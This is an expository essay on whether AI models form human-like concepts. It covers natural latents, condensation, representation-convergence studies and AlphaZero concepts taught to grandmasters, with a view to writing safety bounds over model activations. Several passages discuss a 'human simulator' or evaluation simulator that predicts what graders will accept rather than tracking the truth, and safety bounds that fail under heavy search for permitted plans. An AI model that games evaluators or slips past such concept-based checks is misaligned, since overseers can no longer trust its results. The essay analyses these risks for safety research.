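Wentworth and Lorell also show that if a person's latent mediates, it must be a natural latent for this guarantee to hold. The AI might take $X_1$ itself as its latent. This mediates, since someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more about it from $X_2$. For the translation to work in this case, $X_1$ alone must determine the person's concept. The AI might instead take $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too, which makes the concept redundant.

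Real concepts rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. Let $H(R \mid X_1)$ be the average uncertainty about $R$ that remains after seeing $X_1$, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If neither part leaves more than $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, and each part still reveals at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits about the other once $M$ is known, then

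$$H(R \mid M) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

### A coin tossed 1,000 times

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. We toss the coin 1,000 times and split the results into two halves. The halves need to be this large because a single toss gives very little information about the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends the same approach for rolls of a biased die.

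Given the bias, the halves are independent, so the mediation error is zero. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias, with a standard error of at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 500} \approx 0.022$, or 2.2 percentage points. For example, a half with 300 heads gives an estimate of roughly 60%. The other half usually gives a slightly different estimate, so the bias is only approximately redundant.

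Suppose one person thinks in terms of the bias and another considers only whether a half contains more heads than tails. Wentworth and Lorell work out a similar case with two batches of 1,000 tosses. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits. With halves of 500, these figures rise to about 0.08 and 0.16 bits.

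Translating in the other direction fails. "More heads than tails" is close to redundant but doesn't mediate. *$500 Bounty Problem* makes this point about a coarse label for a coin's bias. If the first half contains 450 heads, the second will probably contain about 450 too, but someone who knew only that the coin favours heads would expect about 375.

How finely people draw a concept therefore affects whether it translates. If they round the bias to the nearest percentage point, the estimates from the two halves will often differ. If they round it to "mostly heads" or "mostly tails", they lose information that the halves share. With more tosses, they can round more finely. If a safety bound sets a threshold more finely than the evidence in each part supports, the threshold is likely to shift in translation.

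Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a looser kind of redundancy, in which one part may leave uncertainty about the latent as long as the other part wouldn't reduce it. In a post introducing *Natural Latents*, they reported a proof that wherever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that a related result was wrong. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) gives a replacement that uses a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. The proof of the theorem about mediation and redundancy doesn't depend on this result.

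### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but the translation could be extremely long, as it would be for a predictor that represents only atoms. An AI that used the raw data as its latent would satisfy the theorem without having formed any concepts.

The same gap appears in trained networks. When a network reads the first half of a text and predicts the second, its predictions depend on the first half only through the activations it carries forward, so those activations mediate at least between the first half and the network's own predictions. If the predictions are right, any concept that people could read from either half is encoded somewhere in the activations. But it may be spread across all of them in a way that no linear probe or dictionary feature would find.

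The two sides must also make the same predictions about the two parts. They can disagree about everything else, which helps when an AI knows far more than people do. But it may not be enough for their predictions to be nearly the same. For example, suppose two machines each print a file of ten million random binary digits. A person thinks the files are unrelated. An AI agrees but allows a one-in-a-million chance that the second machine copies the first. By one standard measure, their predictions differ by little more than a millionth of a bit. Yet the AI's natural latent includes the whole file whenever the second machine copies it. This averages about ten bits of information, for which the person has no corresponding concept.

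Rare dangers are a problem for the approximate version too, because it only limits average uncertainty. If one plan in 10,000 involves a hidden theft, someone who knows only this rate has about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether a given plan involves one. A guarantee of at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty would therefore hold even if the AI's latents contained no information about theft. Developers would need a separate guarantee for the dangerous cases, where they have the least data.

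### Diamonds, pathogens and coercion

"Diamond" seems to meet the conditions well. Any fragment of the stone has the same crystal structure, and once we know that structure, we can learn little about the flaws in one fragment from those in another. But this depends on choosing fragments of the stone as the parts. If the parts are the pictures from two cameras and a thief has tampered with both, the pictures share the appearance of a diamond. The theorem would then guarantee a translation of "looks like a diamond", the concept that the human simulator uses in the vault.

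"Pathogen" is a more mixed case. Samples from two patients infected with the same strain contain nearly the same genome, so either sample identifies the strain, and most other differences between the samples are unrelated. A strain is therefore a good candidate for a natural latent. But whether a strain counts as a pathogen also depends on the host, since some bacteria that are harmless in the gut can cause a serious infection in the blood. A bound on named strains should translate more reliably than one on pathogens in general.

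"Coercion" looks much harder. "Pay by Friday or I'll tell your employer" and "Pay by Friday or we'll cut off your electricity" have the same form, but most people would call only one of them blackmail. That depends on who is entitled to demand what and on the other person's alternatives. Neither the words nor the payment reveals all of this, so the concept isn't redundant across those two parts. A language model could still learn when people call something coercion, because human writing is full of such judgements. But like the human simulator, it would then be tracking people's verdicts rather than coercion itself.

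### Wentworth's hope and Yudkowsky's doubts

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect minds to use natural latents even when they don't have to. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains everything two parts share, so a system with limited capacity has reason to store it instead of something larger. It is also the largest summary that every part contains, so a system with missing or faulty inputs has reason to track it.

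Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that their views differ mostly because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth cites Yudkowsky's earlier claim that an AI's thoughts would be utterly alien, even if people could see what lay behind the numbers. He argues that such an AI couldn't follow instructions faithfully because it couldn't represent what the words mean, and that reading its activations would give only weak correlations that fail in new situations. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

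Yudkowsky's reply, posted under the essay, is milder than that description. He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and much more in concepts that depend on how a mind itself works, which he calls reflective. For example, a person finds some things "easy to understand" partly because understanding takes effort. An AI with nothing like effort might instead classify problems by which of seven methods solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective. He also doubts that developers could reliably make an AI pursue a goal even if it had the right concept, and thinks this is probably where he and Wentworth disagree more. A safety bound avoids some of that problem because it can stop the system without giving it the right goal.

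Deciding which concepts are reflective isn't easy. When a reader asked for examples, one person listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Another objected to "marriage", because a Catholic priest might say that a couple with an annulment had never been married, while other people would say they had. "Coercion" seems at least as easy to dispute in this way.

One argument against AIs having extremely alien concepts is that an AI with no grasp of human concepts couldn't learn from human books and would have to rediscover science through its own slow experiments. Another reader argued that an AI that predicts people efficiently will probably represent their values, because treating people as pursuing goals is a way to predict them with little compute. People could then find those values in the network, even if the AI didn't share them.

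Playing devil's advocate, Wentworth replied that an AI could do well in an exam by predicting which answers the graders will mark correct, without thinking in their terms. Such an AI would be an evaluation simulator, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorems, and its good marks would not show how it behaves when no person can judge the result.

### Sharks, dolphins and fragile agreement

Learners could converge on the same concepts without those concepts being natural in Wentworth's sense. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares learning to evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. But that shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which hunt in the same sea but have none, look completely different. In the same way, learners might develop similar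 concepts when their data, pressures and designs are similar, and develop different ones when any of these changes.

Much of the agreement between learners comes from the need to save memory. An apple has around $10^{25}$ details at the atomic level, but a few numbers for its position and motion are often enough. According to the essay, almost any learner in our universe is therefore likely to treat some things as objects, but learners are less likely to agree on concepts that depend on their senses or on the scale at which they live.

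Its main evidence of fragility comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier gives photographs of apples the same label that people do, but a change that people barely notice can make it output "toaster" with high confidence. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of an image. Attacks on these classifiers then had to make changes that people could understand. For example, an attack turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The more human-like concept of an elephant depended on how the researchers had designed the classifier.

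A safety bound built on such a concept could fail, as in the vault example, when a system searches hard for permitted plans. The experiment also suggests a remedy. Developers could work out which parts of a model's design and training keep the concepts aligned, and preserve those parts in the next version.

Defenders of natural abstractions doubt that the two hypotheses are so different. One reader replied that the pressures Wentworth's argument relies on, to predict well and to use few resources, apply to almost every learner. If these pressures are enough to produce a concept, changing the architecture shouldn't remove it. According to the essay, natural latents are one source of convergence but don't explain all of it. Agreement between today's networks can't settle the question, since they share much of their design and training data. The same reader also guessed that "good", as people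 understand it, is not a natural abstraction.

### Whether concepts depend on purposes

A gardener calls a plant a weed when it grows where nobody wants it, so a complete botanical description of the plant would not show whether it was a weed. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis argue that many concepts depend on the observer in a similar way. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) disputes that a wide variety of systems will converge on the same abstractions, and cites an earlier essay arguing that natural abstractions are observer-dependent.

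Even similarity can depend on the choice of coordinates. Colours that cluster tightly by their red, green and blue values may be scattered by hue, saturation and lightness. Natural latents avoid this problem because changing the coordinates doesn't change whether two parts are independent. But someone still has to choose the parts. In the two-camera example, different parts can give "diamond" or "looks like a diamond", and people choose between them according to what they want to protect.

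A defender can reply that a purpose only selects which facts matter and doesn't invent them. If we tell an AI which plants a gardener wants, it has what it needs to find the weeds. This reply works when people can state the purpose fully, but it works less well for "coercion", where much of the dispute is about the purpose itself.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation takes account of purposes by starting from a list of questions. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at once. Each notebook at the desk is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

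Suppose the desk answers questions about fluids and about animal populations. Each answer needs ten pages, and four of those pages, on differential equations, are the same for both:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 16 | 16 |
| A separate notebook for each question | 10 | 20 |
| A notebook on equations and two shorter ones | 10 | 16 |

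Only the last arrangement is as short as possible in every case. Eisenstat calls this perfect condensation. In the mathematical version, latents replace notebooks, and entropy replaces page counts. He proves that two systems of latents that come close to perfect condensation for the same questions must approximately correspond.

Condensation can handle information that only some parts share, which a single natural latent can't. Like natural latents, it is meant to get from agreement on a few variables to agreement on abstract concepts, as *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) puts it. Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent things. But Demski notes that condensation, as it stands, also gives a single correct set of latents for a given set of questions, apart from relabelling. A regulator and a company that cared about different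 questions could still end up with different concepts.

Demski also describes serious limits. Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, so a clerk who must calculate for a thousand years to use a short notebook counts as efficient.

*Research directions in condensation* (2026) explores weaker forms of agreement. For example, two people might record the path of a point that moves up or down at random, one step at a time. One records its position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on, while the other divides the time differently. Their records won't match one for one, but each of one person's entries depends mostly on a few of the other's. That would be enough for many safety bounds, since a developer could write one forbidden concept as a condition on several native features. So far, the examples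 that satisfy the theory's stronger conditions are artificial, such as observations that are each the sum of the rolls of two biased dice, and the paper calls for more realistic ones.

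## Measuring whether networks form the same concepts as people

Theory can show when two learners must share a concept, but only experiments can show how often they do. Many of these experiments compare networks with each other, while others measure how well networks agree with people on average. A safety bound depends more narrowly on agreement at the edges of a category. A network and a person may agree that "pay or I'll hurt you" is a threat, but the difficult cases for a bound are veiled threats, jokes and stern warnings. A network could closely resemble other networks, and agree with people on most examples, yet classify these difficult cases differently than people do.

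### Comparing neighbours

We can't compare two networks' activations number by number. One network may use 768 numbers and another 4,096, and the first number in one doesn't correspond to the first number in the other. Researchers therefore often compare which items produce similar activations in each network.

Imagine two networks that represent each of five animals with a single number. Network A arranges them partly by whether they fly, and network B by ancestry:

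| Animal | Position in A | Nearest in A | Position in B | Nearest in B | Same neighbour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0 | Sparrow | 0 | Sparrow | Yes |
| Sparrow | 1 | Robin | 1 | Robin | Yes |
| Bat | 3 | Sparrow | 8 | Mouse | No |
| Mouse | 7 | Bat | 10 | Bat | Yes |
| Penguin | 12 | Mouse | 3 | Sparrow | No |

Three of the five animals have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the score is 0.6. Each animal has four possible neighbours, so networks that had nothing in common would score 0.25 on average. With $n$ items and the $k$ nearest neighbours of each, the score is

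$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ is the set of item $i$'s neighbours in network A, and the vertical bars count how many neighbours the two sets share. The chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

Both mismatches concern animals that might confuse someone learning the word "bird". If a developer moved a rule about birds from network B to network A, the rule could stop covering the penguin and start covering the bat, and a score of 0.6 would not show this. The score also doesn't depend on distances, so doubling every position in A would leave it unchanged.

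The same method can compare a network that processes images with one that processes text. Researchers feed pictures to the first and their captions to the second, then check whether a picture's neighbours correspond to its caption's neighbours.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like two shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should recover much the same structure.

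Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could solve more tasks were more similar to each other. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each pair, they measured how much the picture's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model overlapped with the caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

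Their study of colour is more relevant to human concepts. They arranged colours by how often they occur together in images, and compared the result with arrangements from language models trained only on text. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

The mathematical part of their argument assumes that each kind of data carries complete information about the events behind it. They acknowledge that real data often doesn't. A description can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

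### Translating between networks without paired examples

If two networks organise texts in the same way, it might be possible to translate between them without any text that both have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with a method called vec2vec, which works on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a whole text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

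The method maps embeddings from both models into a shared space and back out. During training, an embedding translated from the first model's space to the second's and back must return to roughly where it started. The translations must also preserve how similar texts are to each other, and a separate network trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones must fail.

To test a translation, the researchers checked whether the nearest real embedding in the second model belonged to the same text. These are the results for translating from a model called GTR to one called E5, which have different underlying designs:

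| Test texts | Average similarity to the correct embedding | Correct embedding is the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 0.83 | 84% |
| Tweets | 0.80 | 53% |
| Medical records | 0.82 | 1% |

The average similarity hardly changes, but the share of exact matches falls sharply. For this pair of models, one of the worst, about 1,400 of the 8,192 candidate medical records were typically at least as close to the translation as the correct one. Medical records probably resemble each other so much that a translation can be close to the right record but closer to others. Across pairs of models with different underlying designs, accuracy on medical records ranged from 1% to 60%, while most pairs did very well on the familiar kind of text.

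So vec2vec is strong evidence that text models share a lot of structure. It might also let developers transfer a safety bound from one model to another without labelling new examples. But a bound that had to distinguish one disease from another might not work after the transfer, and a developer who checked only the average similarity wouldn't notice. These embeddings also come from models built to represent the meaning of whole texts, and the activations in the middle of a chatbot may not translate as easily.

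### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can score higher on many similarity measures for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. Some measures rise automatically when networks use more activations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two with 10 layers each have only 100.

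To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the best score, and repeated this many times. They then used $\tau$, roughly the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a score of 0.30 with $\tau = 0.20$ becomes 0.125. With a common measure of overall similarity, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. With neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that their overall arrangements or distances converge. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

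You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that two networks shared. In the animal example, network A links robin to sparrow, sparrow to bat, bat to mouse and mouse to penguin. Network B links robin to sparrow, sparrow to penguin, penguin to bat and bat to mouse. The networks share two of their four links, so the score is 0.5. On real networks, this score also generally rose with the models' capacity. But when You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the upward trend flattened. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues' idealised argument predicts matching distances, which neighbour overlap doesn't measure.

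A safety bound often depends on those distances, since a probe's threshold is a distance along some direction. Both animal networks link the bat to the mouse, but the distance between them is 4 in network A and 2 in network B. A rule that covered everything within 3 units of "mouse" would include the bat only in network B.

### Broad categories and fine details

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many items the researchers compare. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore compared a vision model and a language model on much larger collections. The overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million.

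In Koepke and colleagues' example of why agreement drops, a larger collection lets the vision model find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. Both are good matches, but by different standards of similarity. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the drop isn't an inevitable result of using more pictures. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of network seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

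The same researchers tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer become more similar to vision models as they improve on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspect that poor captions hide part of the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people wrote for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length.

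This is a good reason not to dismiss the convergence trend. However, Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pictures, so their results don't show that vision and language models agree on fine details. Even with good captions, the overlap between vision and language models was a little above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models that process the same kind of data.

Agreement on broad categories can still be useful. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a system that writes captions by connecting an image network to a language model through one linear map. The researchers fitted the map on about 30,000 captioned pictures and trained the language model on text alone. In selected examples, the system produced captions such as "A surfer riding a wave on a surfboard." Identifying a surfer and a wave takes less agreement than deciding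 whether a chemical procedure is routine or dangerous.

### Choosing the odd one out

People don't have embeddings that researchers can read, so comparisons with people usually start from their judgements. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an experiment in which online workers saw photographs of three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854, and chose the one least similar to the other two. The third object provides a context that affects which two seem most alike. Tomato and milk belong together as food when the third object is a table, but if it is wine, the milk may go with the wine instead.

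This collection, known as THINGS, later grew to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). To get a network's answer, researchers calculate how similar its activations are for each pair of objects. The object left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People often disagree, so even a perfect model of the average person would match a person's choice only about 67% of the time, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports.

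*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) applies this test to representations from LLaMA3-70B, a language model. The representations scored below the estimated maximum of 67.7%. The comparison is demanding because people had judged photographs, while the model's representations came from language.

A network that reached the maximum could still have a badly wrong concept of a particular object, because each object appears in only 3 of every 1,854 triplets, or 0.16%. If a network matched people as well as possible on everything else but gave the wrong answer on every triplet containing a gun, its score would fall from about 67.2% to 67.1%. Nobody would notice that drop, because the maximum itself is uncertain by about one percentage point. A developer who cared about the network's concept of a gun would have to test those triplets separately.

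People's answers may also be more consistent across tasks than a model's. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares different ways of estimating how people organise the same 30 items, including lists of features and 3,600 judgements of which words are most similar. The researchers used 90% of the similarity judgements to place the words on a three-dimensional map, which predicted the remaining judgements with 75% accuracy, about the rate at which people agreed with each other. The paper concludes that language models lack this consistency across tasks, although the models of 2023 were much weaker than today's. If a network's concepts do shift with the task, a good score on odd-one-out questions may not carry over to the task where a safety bound has to work.

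### Typical and borderline members

Most people would call an orange a fruit without hesitation, but may be less sure about a squash. In the 1970s, psychologists including Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as much better examples than others. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used data from three of these studies to test more than 40 language models. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

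They first had a computer use each model's representations to sort the items into as many groups as people had used. They compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means identical. The average score, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. The models therefore share many of people's broad categories, but larger models don't reliably match people better.

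The models did much worse at ranking items within a category by typicality. For most of them, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2. This comparison used the representations words have when they enter the network, before it processes any context. Deeper layers matched the broad categories better, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the information needed to specify the categories to a penalty for the spread of items within each category. By this measure, the models' groups are more efficient than human ones. But the spread is calculated from distances between the models' own representations, and the sorting method is designed to produce groups with little spread. This probably gives the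 models' groups an advantage, so the result is weaker evidence about human thought than the typicality ratings are.

Typicality also differs from category membership, which matters more for a safety bound. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is definitely a bird. A network could rank birds by typicality very differently from people and still agree with them about which animals are birds. One of the three classic studies also recorded how certain people were that an item belonged to a category, which is closer to what a safety bound requires. A similar study of threats, fraud or weapons would be more useful to a developer than another study of everyday categories such as fruit.

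### What these measurements can say about safety

Shared training data may explain much of the similarity. Networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so they pick up human decisions about what is worth distinguishing. The cause of the match may not matter to a developer whose model learns mainly from human text. But if a later version learns mostly by trial and error, or from scientific instruments, the match could weaken, and the developer could not detect this from measurements on the earlier version.

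Using everyday objects also limits what the tests can settle. Wentworth and Yudkowsky would both predict close agreement about tomatoes and tables, because Yudkowsky's doubts mostly concern reflective concepts such as human values. To test their disagreement, researchers could ask people and networks to pick the odd one out among a debt reminder, a blackmail note and a legal warning. They would also need to choose many borderline examples of each concept, because a random sample of messages would contain mostly easy cases.

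The most capable models are harder to examine. Shani and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5 or Claude because they had no access to the models' internal representations. Researchers can ask such a model which object is the odd one out, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes prompts like this for models that process both images and text. But an answer that matches people's doesn't show that the activations are arranged the same way. The model may have learned to predict what people would say, as the human simulator does in the diamond vault. If a safety bound is written over activations, the company that owns the model would have to test how they are arranged or give an outside auditor access to do so.

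### Training networks towards human judgements

A poor match with people need not be permanent. Developers can train a network on odd-one-out judgements directly. In a simple version, $s_{12}$, $s_{13}$ and $s_{23}$ are the similarities between the network's representations of three objects, and the probability of treating objects 1 and 2 as the matching pair is

$$p_{12} = \frac{e^{s_{12}}}{e^{s_{12}}+e^{s_{13}}+e^{s_{23}}}.$$

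If tomato and milk have a similarity of 2 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, the network pairs tomato with milk with probability 0.79. Training then moves the two representations closer together, relative to the third, if 95% of people make that choice, and further apart if only half do. The network can therefore learn where people disagree, which would help a safety bound send disputed cases to a person.

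*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) is about training vision models towards human judgements, on distinctions ranging from fine to broad. The brain-in-the-loop paper explores brain activity as a training signal, and uses the THINGS judgements to check whether the resulting models judge similarity more like people do.

Training a model to give a picture and its caption similar representations doesn't guarantee that the representations will agree on every measure. Developers trained CLIP and SigLIP 2 this way, but when Herbst and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between pictures and captions, both scored lower than some pairs of vision and language models that nobody had trained together. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained for the same purpose, scored highest of all. Developers therefore have to measure the kind of agreement they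 need instead of assuming that training produced it.

Another difficulty is that 4.7 million judgements cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion triplets that the 1,854 objects in THINGS can form. A model trained on them has to generalise to the rest, and the judgements contain little about rare or dangerous things. Developers could collect more judgements on borderline cases of the concepts they want to forbid, where each one would be most informative.

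Training on human judgements can also remove a distinction that a safety bound needs. Suppose a network represents a real diamond and a perfect fake differently because it detects a difference that people can't see. People shown photographs of the two would call them identical, so training on their judgements would push the two representations together. The network's representations would then match people's judgements more closely, but a bound against stealing the diamond would be less able to detect that a fake had replaced it. Developers could reduce this risk by leaving the original network unchanged and training a separate set of representations on top of it. A bound could then use human-like categories and still have access to the difference the original network detected.

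## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

If a network relies on a concept that people don't have, an auditor could try to learn it by studying examples. People would keep their own concepts and add the network's one at a time, which is much less drastic than replacing their whole Bayes net with a better one, as in the speculative scheme for the diamond vault. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried adding concepts this way with four of the world's best chess players. PNAS later published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

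The concepts came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Many of its concepts are still familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the concepts that people lacked.

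### Finding a concept in a plan

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before moving, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The search produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones, and Schut and colleagues look for a direction in the network's activations that separates the preferred line from the rejected ones.

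Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected line. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ \ge\ v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t \le T,$$

where $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$ and $T$ is the length of the line. Minimising this sum pushes most of the numbers to zero. As written, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the condition, so the calculation needs some minimum gap between the two sides.

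Suppose a layer has two activations and the preferred line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at each step. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 2), while the rejected line gives (1, 1) and then (1, 3). The smallest vector that meets this requirement is (0.5, 0), which scores the preferred line 1.5 and then 2, and the rejected line 0.5 both times. Its second entry is 0 because the second activation isn't needed to separate the lines.

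The search supplies the two groups, so nobody has to label anything. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off at later moves, which makes $v$ less likely to mix several concepts.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. The researchers concentrated on two layers where the network's activations spanned more independent directions for AlphaZero's games than for grandmasters' games. In layer 19, for example, they spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

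### Keeping what is new and teachable

Many of the resulting vectors described a familiar idea or applied to only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues first collected example positions, which they call prototypes, for each vector. They ran AlphaZero's search on other positions and kept those where the vector scored the preferred line at least as high as a rejected one at every step.

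They then tried to teach each concept to another network. For the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained it on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, and tested it on the rest. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the prototypes taught something that general practice did not. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

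The second filter was for novelty. The researchers calculated the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, and separately for human games, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each set. The novelty score is

$$\text{error with human directions} - \text{error with AlphaZero's directions}.$$

Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4), the human games supply the direction (1, 0), and AlphaZero's games supply (0, 1). The squared errors are then 16 and 9, and the score is 16 − 9 = 7. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

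The filter compares recorded games as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely appears in games. The grandmasters' reactions were therefore important additional evidence. The players called some of the moves "something new" and "not natural".

### The test with four players

All four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of ranked players and had held a world championship title. Each received three or four concepts, with four positions per concept, and wrote down what they would play and why. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally, they solved new positions for the same concepts. Positions were randomly assigned to come before or after the study phase, and the players were not told which ones shared a concept.

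A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which doesn't match the scores beside it. Nearly half of the total gain came from the first player, whose starting score was zero.

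Each player studied different concepts, so the evidence about any one concept comes from one player and roughly eight positions. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. The smallest one consistent with these results is about 0.32 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The gain is still probably not luck, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

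A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters. In the teachability test, some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control. Without the same comparison for people, we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned particular concepts or just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for ideas that aren't obvious. Their results with the student networks give some reason for doubt, because students taught one concept also got better at random positions.

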